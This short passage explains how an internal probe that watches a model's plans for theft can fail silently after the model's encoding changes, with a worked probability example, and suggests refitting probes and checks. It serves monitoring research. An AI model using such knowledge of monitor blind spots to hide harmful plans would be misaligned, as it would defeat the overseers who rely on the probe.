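When a model's encoding changes, the lack of an alarm from an old probe may no longer be evidence that a plan is harmless. Suppose 10% of plans involve theft, and in the old model the probe raised an alarm for 80% of thefts and 5% of harmless plans. The lack of an alarm then reduced the probability of theft to about 2%. If the probe raises an alarm for only 5% of thefts in the new model, and still for 5% of harmless plans, the lack of an alarm leaves the probability at 10%.

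If a refitted probe recovers information that the old one missed, the encoding has probably changed. If it doesn't, the model may have lost the information or may encode it in a form that this kind of reader can't extract. A more expressive kind of reader can help, with the same checks as before on the raw input and an untrained model.
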